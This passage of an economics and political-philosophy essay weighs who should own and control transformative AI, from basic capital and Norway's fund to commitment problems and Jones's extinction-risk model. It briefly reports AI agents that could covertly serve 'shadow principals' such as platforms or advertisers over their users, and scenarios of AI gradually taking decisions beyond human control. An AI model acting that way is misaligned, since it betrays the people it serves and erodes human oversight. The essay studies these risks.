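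The philosopher John Rawls adopted Meade's term. Many readers had thought Rawls was defending the welfare state, but he later called this a misunderstanding and accepted some of the blame, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Property-Owning Democracy*. Rawls objected that welfare-state capitalism may pay generous benefits but leaves control of the economy, and of much of political life, "in few hands", as quoted by O'Neill in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*. A property-owning democracy would spread capital and skills beforehand, "to put all citizens in a position to manage their own affairs".

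O'Neill illustrates the difference with a society where a small elite makes all investment and production decisions, but transfers equalize incomes. The elite still decides what jobs exist and what place other people have in the economy. Transfers may even make matters worse if recipients come to see themselves as passive beneficiaries. Rawls also claims that equal opportunity requires widespread ownership of capital. O'Neill finds this less convincing than the argument about power and status, because inheritance taxes and excellent public schools might be enough to secure equal opportunity.

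Huang and Manning write that Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy to every other system, including various forms of socialism. But O'Neill notes that Rawls also favored a "liberal socialism" without private ownership of productive assets. Rawls did not expect widespread ownership to protect politics by itself, and his plan also included measures such as campaign finance reform and public funding of political parties.

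### Equal incomes, unequal ownership

O'Neill's elite also appears in the two policies that Growiec and colleagues compare, equal ownership and a tax on the whole return to capital. Suppose machines do all the work, and the government taxes capital income at a rate τ and pays out the revenue equally. If no capital belongs to foreigners and no money is lost along the way, then

variance of income = (1 − τ)² × variance of capital income,

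with both incomes measured relative to their average. Either equal ownership, which makes the last term zero, or a tax of 100% removes all income inequality.

If machines take over all the remaining work in the 100-person economy, output stays at 54,500, and all of it becomes a return on capital.

| | Each worker's income | Owner's income | Gini for income | Gini for capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
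| No tax | 0 | 54,500 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50% tax, paid out equally | 273 | 27,523 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 90% tax, paid out equally | 491 | 5,941 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 100% tax, paid out equally | 545 | 545 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Equal ownership, no tax | 545 | 545 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone has the same income in the last two rows, but under the 100% tax one person still decides where to build data centers, what the machines produce and who may use them. That person could also spend the company's money on lobbying or a favorite project before there was any profit to tax. Income statistics don't measure this power because they record only what people receive. Wealth statistics would distinguish the two rows, but they wouldn't show a difference in control if some shares had more votes than others.

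A state can also control property without owning any of it on net. Meade calculated that the British state managed 42% of the country's property, including nationalized industries. But it owed private lenders more than this property was worth, so its net ownership was minus 14%. Private bondholders therefore had a claim on much of the income from property that public authorities managed.

Growiec and colleagues suspect that the two policies would eventually produce different incomes as well. Owners facing a tax near 100% would have reason to hide profits, move capital abroad and lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than their returns. They would also have little financial reason to maintain their machines, although the calculation takes output as given. *Universal basic capital* avoids part of this problem because people's income rises automatically with the return on their shares.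 It is also the only policy in the survey that makes ownership itself more equal.

### Shares that people cannot sell

Growiec and colleagues add that the effect of basic capital on inequality would collapse if people could transfer it or accumulate more of it. Poor people would sell their shares to rich people, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) points out. Someone behind on the rent needs cash this month more than dividends over the next forty years.

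Barring people from selling, borrowing against or bequeathing their shares removes much of what Meade valued in property. In Meade's account, owners could defy an employer because they had capital to live on, but these shareholders would have only the dividend. Huang and Manning prefer grants of assets to regular payments partly because the descendants of people who bought homes with government help after the war still benefit from those homes. Shares that expire when the holder dies would bring descendants no such benefit. Holders also couldn't react to bad management by selling, the simplest response open to an ordinary investor. If the shares have no votes either, they amount to a basic income that varies with profits.

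If shares carry votes, a ban on selling them would have the advantage of keeping control of companies dispersed. Democracies ban the sale of political votes for a similar reason, since the rich would buy them. Shareholders would have little of the personal independence Meade described but a lasting part in collective decisions.

### Five designs

The simplest form of universal basic capital gives each person shares in AI companies. Huang and Manning cite a different model for AI, Norway's oil fund. They explain that Norway taxes oil at 78% and puts the money into the fund. The government can spend roughly the fund's expected return. Norway's central bank manages the fund and votes its shares, under rules from the finance ministry and parliament. The fund generally may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, which suits an investor seeking returns without control. Norwegians have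 no individual shares in the fund, so it gives them none of the independence from the state that Meade described.

Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. Trustees appointed by the governor oversee the investments, and the legislature decides how much to pay out. Residents receive cash, but they have no shares to sell and no vote at the companies the fund invests in. They lose the dividend if they move away for good.

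The economist John Roemer designed an economy around shares that people can trade but not cash in. Under the rules in *Equal Shares* (1994), citizens receive an equal number of coupons when they come of age. They use the coupons to buy company shares, which pay dividends in ordinary money and carry votes for at least some of the directors. They can sell a share for coupons but not for money, and everything returns to the state when they die. People can therefore still sell their shares in a badly run company, but the rich can't buy out the poor. The scheme also restricts international capital flows. Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism* explains this as a way to stop citizens from turning coupons into cash indirectly.

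Coupons can't pay for a factory, so companies in Roemer's economy borrow from public banks. The government also sets different interest rates for different industries, which gives officials a large say in what companies build. Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, argues that the plan would create perverse incentives for companies, shareholders, officials and entrepreneurs. For example, elderly shareholders might prefer high dividends now to investments that pay off after they die.

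Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that people, funds and governments all over the world be able to buy their shares. Nobody would receive shares for free. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them or impose confiscatory taxes. Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", though current arrangements match it imperfectly.

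| | Who gets the income | Who may sell | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual shares | Each holder | Nobody, if the shares are to stay dispersed | Each holder, or a fund |
| Norway's fund | The national budget | The fund's managers | The central bank |
| Alaska's fund | Residents, through the dividend, and the state budget | The fund's managers | The fund's managers |
| Roemer's coupons | Each adult | Each adult, but only for coupons | Each adult, or a mutual fund |
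| Bostrom's open investment | Whoever buys shares | Every shareholder | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes |

Bostrom would allow several classes of shares with equal claims on profit but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for AI, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. If a company issues 900 shares with one vote, 90 with ten and 10 with a thousand, holders of the one-vote shares get 90% of the profit but under 8% of the votes, while holders of the 1,000-vote shares get 1% of the profit and 85% of the votes. These numbers are only an illustration. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widespread, but the model does not guarantee this.

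Bostrom and supporters of predistribution also want different things from property rights. Bostrom hopes that investors among the world's political and economic elites will defend AI companies against expropriation, but Huang and Manning fear owners who are powerful enough to do that. If a country adopted open investment and most of its people bought no shares, the promises made to shareholders would make it harder to tax the companies heavily later.

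### Who would vote for small shareholders

Even if everyone had an equal vote, most people would probably not use it. If every American had one vote in a company, each vote would be one of about 300 million. Studying a proposal could take an evening, and one person's vote would almost never change the outcome.

*Interrogations #6. Social empowerment and the economy*, notes from a University of Wisconsin seminar, includes a reply to one participant predicting that most people in Roemer's economy would put their coupons in mutual funds, which would keep dividends nearly equal. The reply concedes that owners would still have trouble controlling managers, but expects the problem to be easier to handle than it is now. Spreading shares might therefore take control away from a dominant owner and leave much of it with executives and fund managers.

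Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already control about 25% of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, according to a 2017 estimate that Bostrom cites. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, since in both cases many people let a few decide for them. But citizens have one vote each and can remove politicians, while investors can move their money to another fund and have more influence if they have more money.

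A public fund could improve on this by letting its members elect the trustees, with one vote each, or instruct them on major questions such as whether a company should release a dangerous model. If the government appoints the trustees instead, as in Alaska, people's influence over the companies depends on their influence over the government, and public ownership adds to the power of whoever governs. That may be acceptable in a healthy democracy, but it gives people little protection against a government that no longer needs its citizens, which is the danger that worries Huang and Manning.

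### People in other countries

National funds leave out foreigners, including those whose wages fall because of the companies in which the funds invest. Measures of inequality within a country can also hide this loss. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, inequality within a country may fall when foreigners own more of its machines, because fewer rich owners live there, even though the country as a whole is poorer.

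Huang and Manning want predistribution to be international. They suggest lower prices for AI in poor regions, international funds for electricity and data centers, and a basic allocation of computing power for every citizen. The allocation would let people decide for themselves what to run, without winning a vote. But unless they or their governments also owned some of the hardware, they would depend on a supplier who could raise the price or cut them off.

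Bostrom's model is open to foreigners who have money. He estimates that stock ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalized AGI and gave all its citizens equal stakes, the coefficient for AGI ownership would be 0.96, since 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. The comparison assumes that people would own AGI companies in roughly the same proportions as other stocks, and it leaves out the extra votes of some share classes. A Japanese engineer with savings could buy a stake under Bostrom's model but would get none from an American project, while an American with no savings would get a stake only from the American project. A farmer in Malawi with no savings would get nothing from either. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organizations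 could buy shares for them and vote on their behalf.

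## The case for sharing control first

Shares in AI companies are worth something only as long as somebody enforces the holders' ownership. People who put shared control first think that neither shares nor payments are safe for those who have no say in the decisions, because whoever decides alone can later decide differently. Some add that it is wrong for people to have to depend on someone else's goodwill, even if the money never stops. A completely trustworthy owner would remove the first worry, about security, but not the second, about domination.

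### Promises made under threat

In the nineteenth century, the elites of Britain and several other Western countries gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) attributes this mainly to the threat of revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, told Parliament, "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution".

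The elites could have tried paying the poor to stay quiet. Acemoglu and Robinson think this often fails because of a *commitment problem*, in which people don't believe a promise because whoever made it will later be free to break it and better off doing so. An elite that faces an angry crowd can promise money for years, but it has no reason to keep paying once the crowd has gone home. Extending the vote changes who sets taxes in later years, so the payments no longer depend on the elite keeping its promise.

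Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. Each year, both sides first learn whether the poor are in a position to revolt. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and sets the tax itself, and the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but it destroys part of the economy's capital before the poor can share it. The elite will therefore make any concession that prevents a revolution, and it prefers the one that leaves it richest.

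In the 100-person economy, AI has cut each worker's wage from 50 to 25, and the owner offers a top-up of 25. If workers value a unit of income next year at 0.95 of a unit now, a steady income is worth 20 times its yearly amount.

| What a worker expects | Value today |
|---|---|
| 50 every year, guaranteed | 1,000 |
| The top-up this year and then in half of all years | 762.5 |
| The top-up this year only | 525 |
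| No top-up | 500 |

More generally, let *q* be the fraction of later years in which the workers could revolt and the owner therefore pays. A worker's income is then worth

525 + 475*q*.

Suppose a revolt would leave each worker with 40 a year, which is worth 800. The workers would reject top-ups they expected in only half of later years, but accept them if *q* were above about 58%. A guarantee of 50 a year would satisfy them whatever the value of *q*. A revolt would have to destroy 93% of this economy to leave each worker with only 40 a year. If it destroyed half, each worker would get 275 a year, and even a guaranteed top-up of 25 would not prevent it. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise find that inequality makes revolutions harder to buy off.

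Surprisingly, workers win the vote when they can rarely threaten revolt, but only transfers when they can threaten it often. Workers who can revolt almost every year can enforce the payments themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the period, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. Workers who expect to lose their power soon have the most reason to insist on something lasting.

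The calculation assumes that workers expect nothing better than payments in later years. If they thought they would win the vote the next time they could revolt, they might accept a payment now, and the owner could put off sharing power.

The vote might bring workers more than a guaranteed 50. In the model, a poor majority sets the highest tax that still raises revenue, because beyond some rate the rich would move their capital into activities the government cannot tax. If that limit were 40%, taxing the owner alone would add about 210 to each worker's wage. Real democracies have not all behaved this way, and Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues describe democracy's effects on inequality as ambiguous.

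A token share of power would not solve the commitment problem. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to some of the poor has no value as a commitment unless the poor become a majority. By the same reasoning, a company that gave the public two of nine board seats would not make its promises more believable.

The model limits how much the elite can pay in one year, which rules out an option that a very rich owner would have. The owner could give each worker 25 now and a fund of 475, which would yield 25 a year at about 5.3% interest. This would cost 49,500, or 95% of the owner's income for one year, and nobody would have to trust the owner to make later payments. It would be predistribution under threat, and the workers would still need some way to stop anyone from taking the fund.

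### What automation would take away

Automation would make strikes less effective and governments less dependent on workers' taxes. If machines also handled security, rulers would no longer need soldiers and police to obey them.

In the calculation, automation would reduce what workers could expect from a revolt. Once a revolt is worth less than 500 to them, they are better off accepting a wage of 25, and the owner need not offer anything more. If everyone foresees this, a promise made today is worth only 525, because the top-up will end when the threat does. Workers would therefore do best to demand a lasting share of power while they can still strike. But an owner who expects to have automated guards in three years has a strong reason to stall.

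Threats of revolt may be brief even without automation. In a model by Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, people rebel only after their living standards fall sharply below what they are used to, and they gradually get used to less. The opportunity for revolt lasts about

(1/γ) ln(Δ/ε)

years, where Δ is the size of the loss, ε is the smallest loss that would make people take part, and γ is the speed at which they adapt. For example, if the sense of loss halves every two years and starts at eight times the threshold, the opportunity lasts six years. Ova, who takes the speeds from research on happiness, estimates four to nine years. Personalized media would also make protest harder to coordinate, because people can share a grievance without knowing how many others share it. But someone who has permanently lost the ability to earn a living may not adapt as quickly as someone who has taken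 a pay cut.

Noreena Hertz, who leads research on AI at the UCL Policy Lab, doubts that the threat would disappear, because she thinks people who have enough to live on but no political power are unlikely to stay docile forever. Data centers and power lines are also easy to damage, at least until machines can guard them well. The security argument is strongest if automation reaches the police and the army, and much weaker if automation stops at office work.

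### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why powerful actors such as states and companies look after ordinary people: people bring in money through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power through votes or credible threats. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools. A technology company pays its engineers well, and may offer perks such as laundry service, because they could otherwise leave for a competitor.

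AI that replaces labor would remove governments' financial reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine compare this to the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty. Rulers who live on oil revenue have little financial reason to educate people whose taxes they don't need.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite pays only when it fears a revolt. Drago and Laine add a reason to invest in people that applies even without that fear. If that reason disappeared, the government might neglect people gradually, without breaking a promise on any particular day. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, for example, but the government would have no economic reason to fund the schools.

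Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other countries' budgets start to look like those of the oil states, they would take that as a sign that the curse has begun. Norway is an awkward example, since they also say it escaped the resource curse thanks to a strong democracy built before it found oil.

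Some oil monarchies, notably Oman, built welfare states under the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine don't expect this to protect people against rulers with advanced AI. The rulers could return to repression whenever it suited them, surveillance would reveal most plots, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat an armed uprising.

Drago and Laine's argument assumes that AI can replace nearly all labor, that its owners keep control of it, and that material incentives outweigh culture and institutions in the long run, though they acknowledge that culture and institutions can resist for some time. Because of the last assumption, they doubt that political reform would be stable on its own. They would also build AI that makes people more productive and give it to as many people as possible, so that the powerful still need them. This could preserve people's leverage for as long as a person with AI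 does better than AI alone. After that, people would depend on owning or controlling their own AI systems, which they also favor.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without anyone seizing power. They use *alignment* to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and apply it to societies as well as to AI. People keep the economy, culture and the state aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need people to run. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use judgment when they apply a harsh law. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more than the explicit kind, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent.

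AI could replace people in each of these roles for sensible reasons. A company that waits for a person to approve every decision loses business to a faster competitor, and a government that does the same may fall behind its rivals. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, other AI systems would draft and apply the laws, and citizens would struggle to understand or challenge the results. People would keep their formal power, but it would have less and less effect on what happened.

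Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in redistribution. The state gains economic leverage over citizens who live on its payments. Redistribution would then fix an economic problem by relying more on the government when it had less reason to serve its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the rich could lose control too. The owner in the 100-person economy might end up approving decisions that no human could check. Dividing the owner's authority equally among all 100 people would not help much then, because AI systems would still make the decisions in practice. So besides sharing control among people, Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how many important decisions AI systems make, limit AI's influence and strengthen human control. They say, though, that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

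Scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI assume that AI will outcompete people in almost every role, and that people will not coordinate to stop the replacement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did some essential work, their implicit influence would shrink but not disappear.

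### Owners who no longer need anyone

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to AI and presents the result as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Elites have always depended on other people's work. Even feudal lords, who forced peasants to work for them, needed those peasants for food. With human-level AI and capable robots, elites would have no material interest in anyone else's health or education, or in supporting a basic income. AI could also suppress dissent and distract people with virtual worlds.

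This danger would remain even if AI were cheap and hundreds of companies sold it. The owners of capital as a group could still do without workers, so workers would still lose their bargaining power.

In Carvalho's account, as revenue from wages fell and more people needed help, a government would have to strike a deal with the AI sector over taxes on companies and capital. The sector would gain influence over what the government funded, so paying for redistribution could itself transfer some decision rights to the people who were paying.

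Carvalho also doesn't expect the elite's moral commitment to democracy to prevent this. People who get everything they need from machines could live apart from everyone else, share few experiences with them, and feel little sense of belonging to the same nation. This is plausible, but nobody can observe such an elite yet, and some very rich people already give money to strangers they will never meet.

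To guard against the danger, Carvalho would use competition policy to limit the accumulation of economic control and choose some legislators at random from the population. Random selection would give ordinary people a share of formal power that did not depend on campaign money. Like the vote, it would be useful only if the government kept obeying the legislature.

### The kindly master

Now suppose the owner is both generous and completely reliable. Every year, for life, the owner adds 475 to each worker's wage of 25, which makes the workers ten times richer than before AI. Because the payments are guaranteed, the workers have no grounds for complaint under the security argument.

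The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people in such a position are still unfree. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he considers an enslaved person with a kindly master who never interferes. If freedom just means that nobody interferes with you, this person is free as long as the master stays kind. Pettit objects that the master could interfere at any time and that the enslaved person lives by the master's permission. *Domination* is his term for being subject to another's unchecked power, even when that power is used kindly. On this view, free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

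Unlike a slaveholder, the owner of the machines cannot stop the workers from leaving, but leaving is a poor option if nobody else can pay them. They may therefore avoid criticizing the owner or objecting to a new data center beside their homes. Pettit's objection would apply even if they spoke freely, because the owner could still stop the payments without giving a reason.

Hertz makes a related complaint about plans from AI companies' leaders. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and paying every American adult a dividend. Hertz argues that such plans share the returns but leave the chips and models with a very wealthy few, and that people would receive "enough to live on but not enough to challenge those in power".

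An obvious reply is that every taxpayer-funded benefit creates dependence. A retired bus driver depends on taxpayers for a pension, and a child at a public school for an education. If such dependence were domination, the welfare state would dominate everyone it helps.

Pettit's defenders can answer that what matters is whether anyone has unchecked power over the payment. The official who handles the bus driver's pension cannot stop it over a political disagreement. The law sets the amount and the conditions, the driver can appeal to a court, and a government that wants to change the law must answer to voters. The generous owner faces no comparable checks. Pettit has supported a basic income for similar reasons, since people with a secure income can refuse a bad employer.

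This answer also limits what the domination argument can justify. Workers don't have to run the data centers to escape domination over their income. A payment might be enough if the law guaranteed it, independent courts enforced it, and only a legislature elected by the recipients could change it. But the owner has other powers. If people needed AI for medical care or to deal with public offices, a company that could cut off its critics would dominate them even if their income was secure. The law would have to check that power too. It would also have to protect the owner, since 99 workers with unlimited power could dominate one person.

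Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, think that people are less free the more likely others are to interfere with them, and that a master's unused power doesn't reduce their freedom any further. On their view, workers should judge the generous owner by how likely the payments are to continue, as the security argument already does. Pettit replies that if they were right, people could make themselves free by flattering their masters until interference became unlikely. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to care about control even when the payments are certain.

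### Whether people would keep the vote

Critics of the security argument point out that people could lose their economic value and still have the vote. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company that people would own but AI systems would run. They answer the objection that such companies might gradually disempower humanity by saying that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only if they had a good record. A government could also tax the companies' assets to pay for a basic income. Since the companies would have registered human owners, they might be easier to govern than anonymous AI agents.

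Retired people offer some support for this reply. Most of them cannot strike and will never serve in an army, but they keep their votes and their pensions. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet had an electorate in which almost everybody was economically dispensable.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take back the vote after extending it. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people again is relatively hard after political parties have formed. If it is hard mainly because people can strike or revolt, automation would make it easier, and the vote might be no safer than a payment. The vote could last longer if the difficulty comes from law, habit and officials who refuse to cooperate.

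Arbel and colleagues do not explain why people's formal power would remain effective after their actual power had gone, but supporters of shared control also need to explain why a formal say would outlast a promise of money. Their best answer is probably that voters should use the power they have now to secure control over whatever could replace it, especially automated police and armed forces. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but they can also join a coup. Machines might be more obedient than soldiers, either to an elected government or to someone who overthrew it, depending on whose instructions they followed and who could change them.

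### Cheap transfers and humane owners

As owners become richer, looking after everyone else costs them less. On the logarithmic measure of well-being, an owner who valued each worker's well-being only a thousandth as much as their own would still choose to restore the workers' incomes. If output then grew another tenfold and wages disappeared, paying every worker 50 would take 0.9% of the owner's income. Critics can therefore say that the security argument works only if owners are more selfish than most people.

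Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, and that geopolitical tensions have risen even though the world is richer than ever. Competition matters most for payments that grow with the economy. Suppose a country taxes its AI capital at 4% a year, the rate in Korinek and Lockwood's simple case, and spends the money on its people, while an otherwise identical rival reinvests everything. After 30 years, the first country will have 29% as much AI capital as its rival. A small fixed payment would hardly slow the growth of the country's AI capital.

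Even a fixed payment might not keep people comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, raising the price of necessities while other goods became abundant. In Carvalho's scenario, people stop learning skills that AI has made unrewarding, human productivity collapses and GDP may shrink. Transfers would be expensive in either case.

Critics can find some evidence in Acemoglu and Robinson's own history that elites can act on their values. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed, since the suffragettes did not pose a serious threat of revolution. They add that votes for women did not greatly affect redistribution from rich to poor. Humane motives may therefore be enough when the elite gives up little, as critics expect would be the case with basic payments in a very rich economy. But an owner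 who would gladly give up 1% of their income might still refuse to let the workers decide what the machines do.

Elites are also divided. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player, but companies and politicians compete with one another. A politician might promise larger dividends to win an election, and an AI company might support them to hurt a competitor. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that party rivalry helped spread the vote, although they think British politicians were mostly trying to limit the damage from a reform they could not avoid. Such rivalry helps ordinary people only while their support is worth having. If they can no longer offer labor or military service, their votes may be the main thing they have left.

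Fear of revolt is unlikely to explain all of today's redistribution. Ova reports that in 2019 the United States, Britain and Finland had similar income inequality before taxes and transfers, with Gini coefficients of around 0.51. After taxes and transfers, the coefficients were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273 respectively. In Ova's model, elites redistribute just enough to prevent a revolution. But rich Finns do not seem to face a greater risk of revolution than rich Americans, so voters, unions and ideas about fairness probably account for much of the difference.

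## People affected who own nothing and receive no transfer

Finns can press for more redistribution because they vote in the state that collects the taxes and pays the benefits. Suppose a company in California automates customer service, and a call-center worker in Manila loses her job. She owns no shares in the company and would receive no transfer, because American taxes fund payments to Americans and a national fund pays its own citizens. She would also have no say in the company's decisions, even if its employees and American voters controlled it together.

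Many residents of countries without AI firms may end up owning no stake in AI and receiving no transfer. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), Clarke and Whittlestone expected wealthier countries to benefit first. Companies with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win more customers and can then acquire still more of these resources.

People who are not born yet have even less influence. Clarke and Whittlestone pointed out that a powerful group could build its values into AI systems that come to control society, and that such systems could pursue the same goals for a very long time. Future people would then live with a decision made before they were born. Some philosophers would also count animals, and perhaps AI systems, among those affected, though people disagree about whether AI systems have interests.

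### What markets leave out

An *externality* is an effect of a decision on people who took no part in it and are neither paid nor charged for it. Factory smoke is the standard example, and a badly guarded AI model that helped someone make a pathogen would be a much worse one. Prices reflect what buyers will pay and what production costs the seller, so they leave out harm to anyone else.

The lost job in Manila is slightly different because the company and its customers may gain more than the worker loses. The change could therefore pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, but nobody who gains has any reason to compensate her.

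Private bargaining might solve some of these problems. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, called harm "a problem of a reciprocal nature", because protecting neighbors from a factory's smoke harms the factory's owner. If the neighbors value clean air more than the owner values the right to pollute, they could pay the owner to stop. If they value it less, the owner could pay them to put up with the smoke.

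Medema (2020) states the Coase theorem in two parts. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. But who holds the rights can still affect which efficient outcome they reach, unless further conditions are met, one of which is that wealth does not limit what people can offer.

Suppose a data center next to a village would earn its owner 1,000, but its noise would make life miserable for 100 villagers. Each villager can afford to pay at most 5 to prevent the noise, but would want at least 20 to accept it. If the owner has the right to build, the villagers can offer only 500, and the owner builds. If the villagers have a right to quiet, the owner would have to pay them 2,000, so the owner gives up the project. Both outcomes are efficient, since no further deal would benefit both sides. The noise would be equally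 unpleasant in either case, but because the villagers are poor, the outcome depends on which side the law gives the right to.

A villager with no money could offer nothing, however bad the noise. Future people can't make an offer, refuse one or sign a contract.

### AI agents that bargain for everyone

Bargaining is rare in practice because people have to find one another, negotiate and enforce the deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Krier argues that AI could make all of this much easier. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Everyone would have an AI agent that knew their preferences and negotiated for them. A family whose child has asthma could have its agent charge diesel trucks for using the street, and a truck's agent would compare the charge with the cost of a detour. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000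 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

Work in this direction has begun. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) describes AI agents that would negotiate for people and check that others keep their agreements.

Easier bargaining would help many people who now can't organize. But the villagers' agents could still offer only 500, even if they agreed on it within a second. Krier proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents for the poor, who would then have a capable negotiator but no more money to offer. Krier accepts that wealth influences what people are willing to pay, and gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash now and so sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. Krier therefore thinks democratic politics has to decide who holds which rights at the start, and would settle some community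 questions by equal votes instead of bids.

Future people have no preferences that an agent could learn. A government could appoint an agent for them, but somebody would have to write its instructions and set its budget, so it would be a guardian. Living people's agents could also have divided loyalties. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that many agents may also serve "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms or advertisers.

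Krier doesn't think bargaining can deal with catastrophic risks. Somebody who wants to release a pathogen will not negotiate, so Krier leaves prevention to the state. But a company might also accept a small risk of catastrophe for a large gain, and the people it exposes may disagree about whether the gain is worth it.

### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose an AI project will make some people richer if it succeeds but will kill everyone if it fails. Let life at present consumption be worth 6 units of well-being and death 0, and suppose that multiplying consumption by *g* adds ln *g*. A person is willing to accept a risk *p* of death if

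(1 − *p*)(6 + ln *g*) ≥ 6,

so the highest acceptable risk is

ln *g* / (6 + ln *g*).

| | Consumption if the project succeeds | Value of present life | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10 times as high | 6 | 27.7% |
| Worker who gains a little | 20% higher | 6 | 2.9% |
| Person who gains nothing | Unchanged | 6 | 0% |
| Most people, if everyone gains equally | 5 times as high | 6 | 21.2% |
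| Person who values life more, if everyone gains equally | 5 times as high | 12 | 11.8% |

The first three people may agree about how dangerous the project is but disagree about whether to go ahead, because they would gain different amounts. An owner who decides alone will proceed at a risk of 20%, even though the worker would accept a risk of less than 3% and the third person would accept none. Someone whose income fell would reject the project even if it carried no risk.

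Transfers narrow the disagreement. If everyone's consumption rises fivefold, the acceptable risks range from 11.8% to 21.2% instead of from zero to 27.7%. But people would still disagree about a risk of 15%. To accept a risk of 20%, someone who values life at 6 would need about 4.5 times as much consumption, while someone who values it at 12 would need 20 times as much. The owner can't tell these people apart, because anyone could claim to value life at 12 to get the larger payment.

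### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The figure of 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). Estimates for the United States value the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years at around $10 million. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. Using it for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*rT*), where *r* is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δ*T*), where δ is the yearly risk. Society does best to keep using the AI until a year of life is worth *r*/δ years of consumption. People value their lives more as they get richer, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the risk.

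If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If well-being is the logarithm of consumption, society reaches that point after 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold is five years of consumption. Americans already value a year of life at six years of consumption, so in that case society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

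The logarithm also matters a great deal because it puts no upper limit on well-being. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than the logarithm implies, at a rate set by a number γ, which is 1 for the logarithm. If γ is 2 and present life is still worth 6, well-being cannot exceed 7, however rich a person becomes.

In a second model, Jones assumes a single risk of extinction when society adopts the AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking.

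| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one because they add years of life rather than consumption within each year.

These results weaken the case for relying on transfers. If γ is 2 in the example of the AI project, unlimited consumption raises a person's well-being from 6 to 7, so the highest risk that person would accept is one in seven, or 14.3%. Jones's figure of 7.1% is half as high because it allows for the 2% yearly growth that people could expect without AI. If the risk were 20%, no amount of money could persuade anyone with these preferences to consent, though a longer life might.

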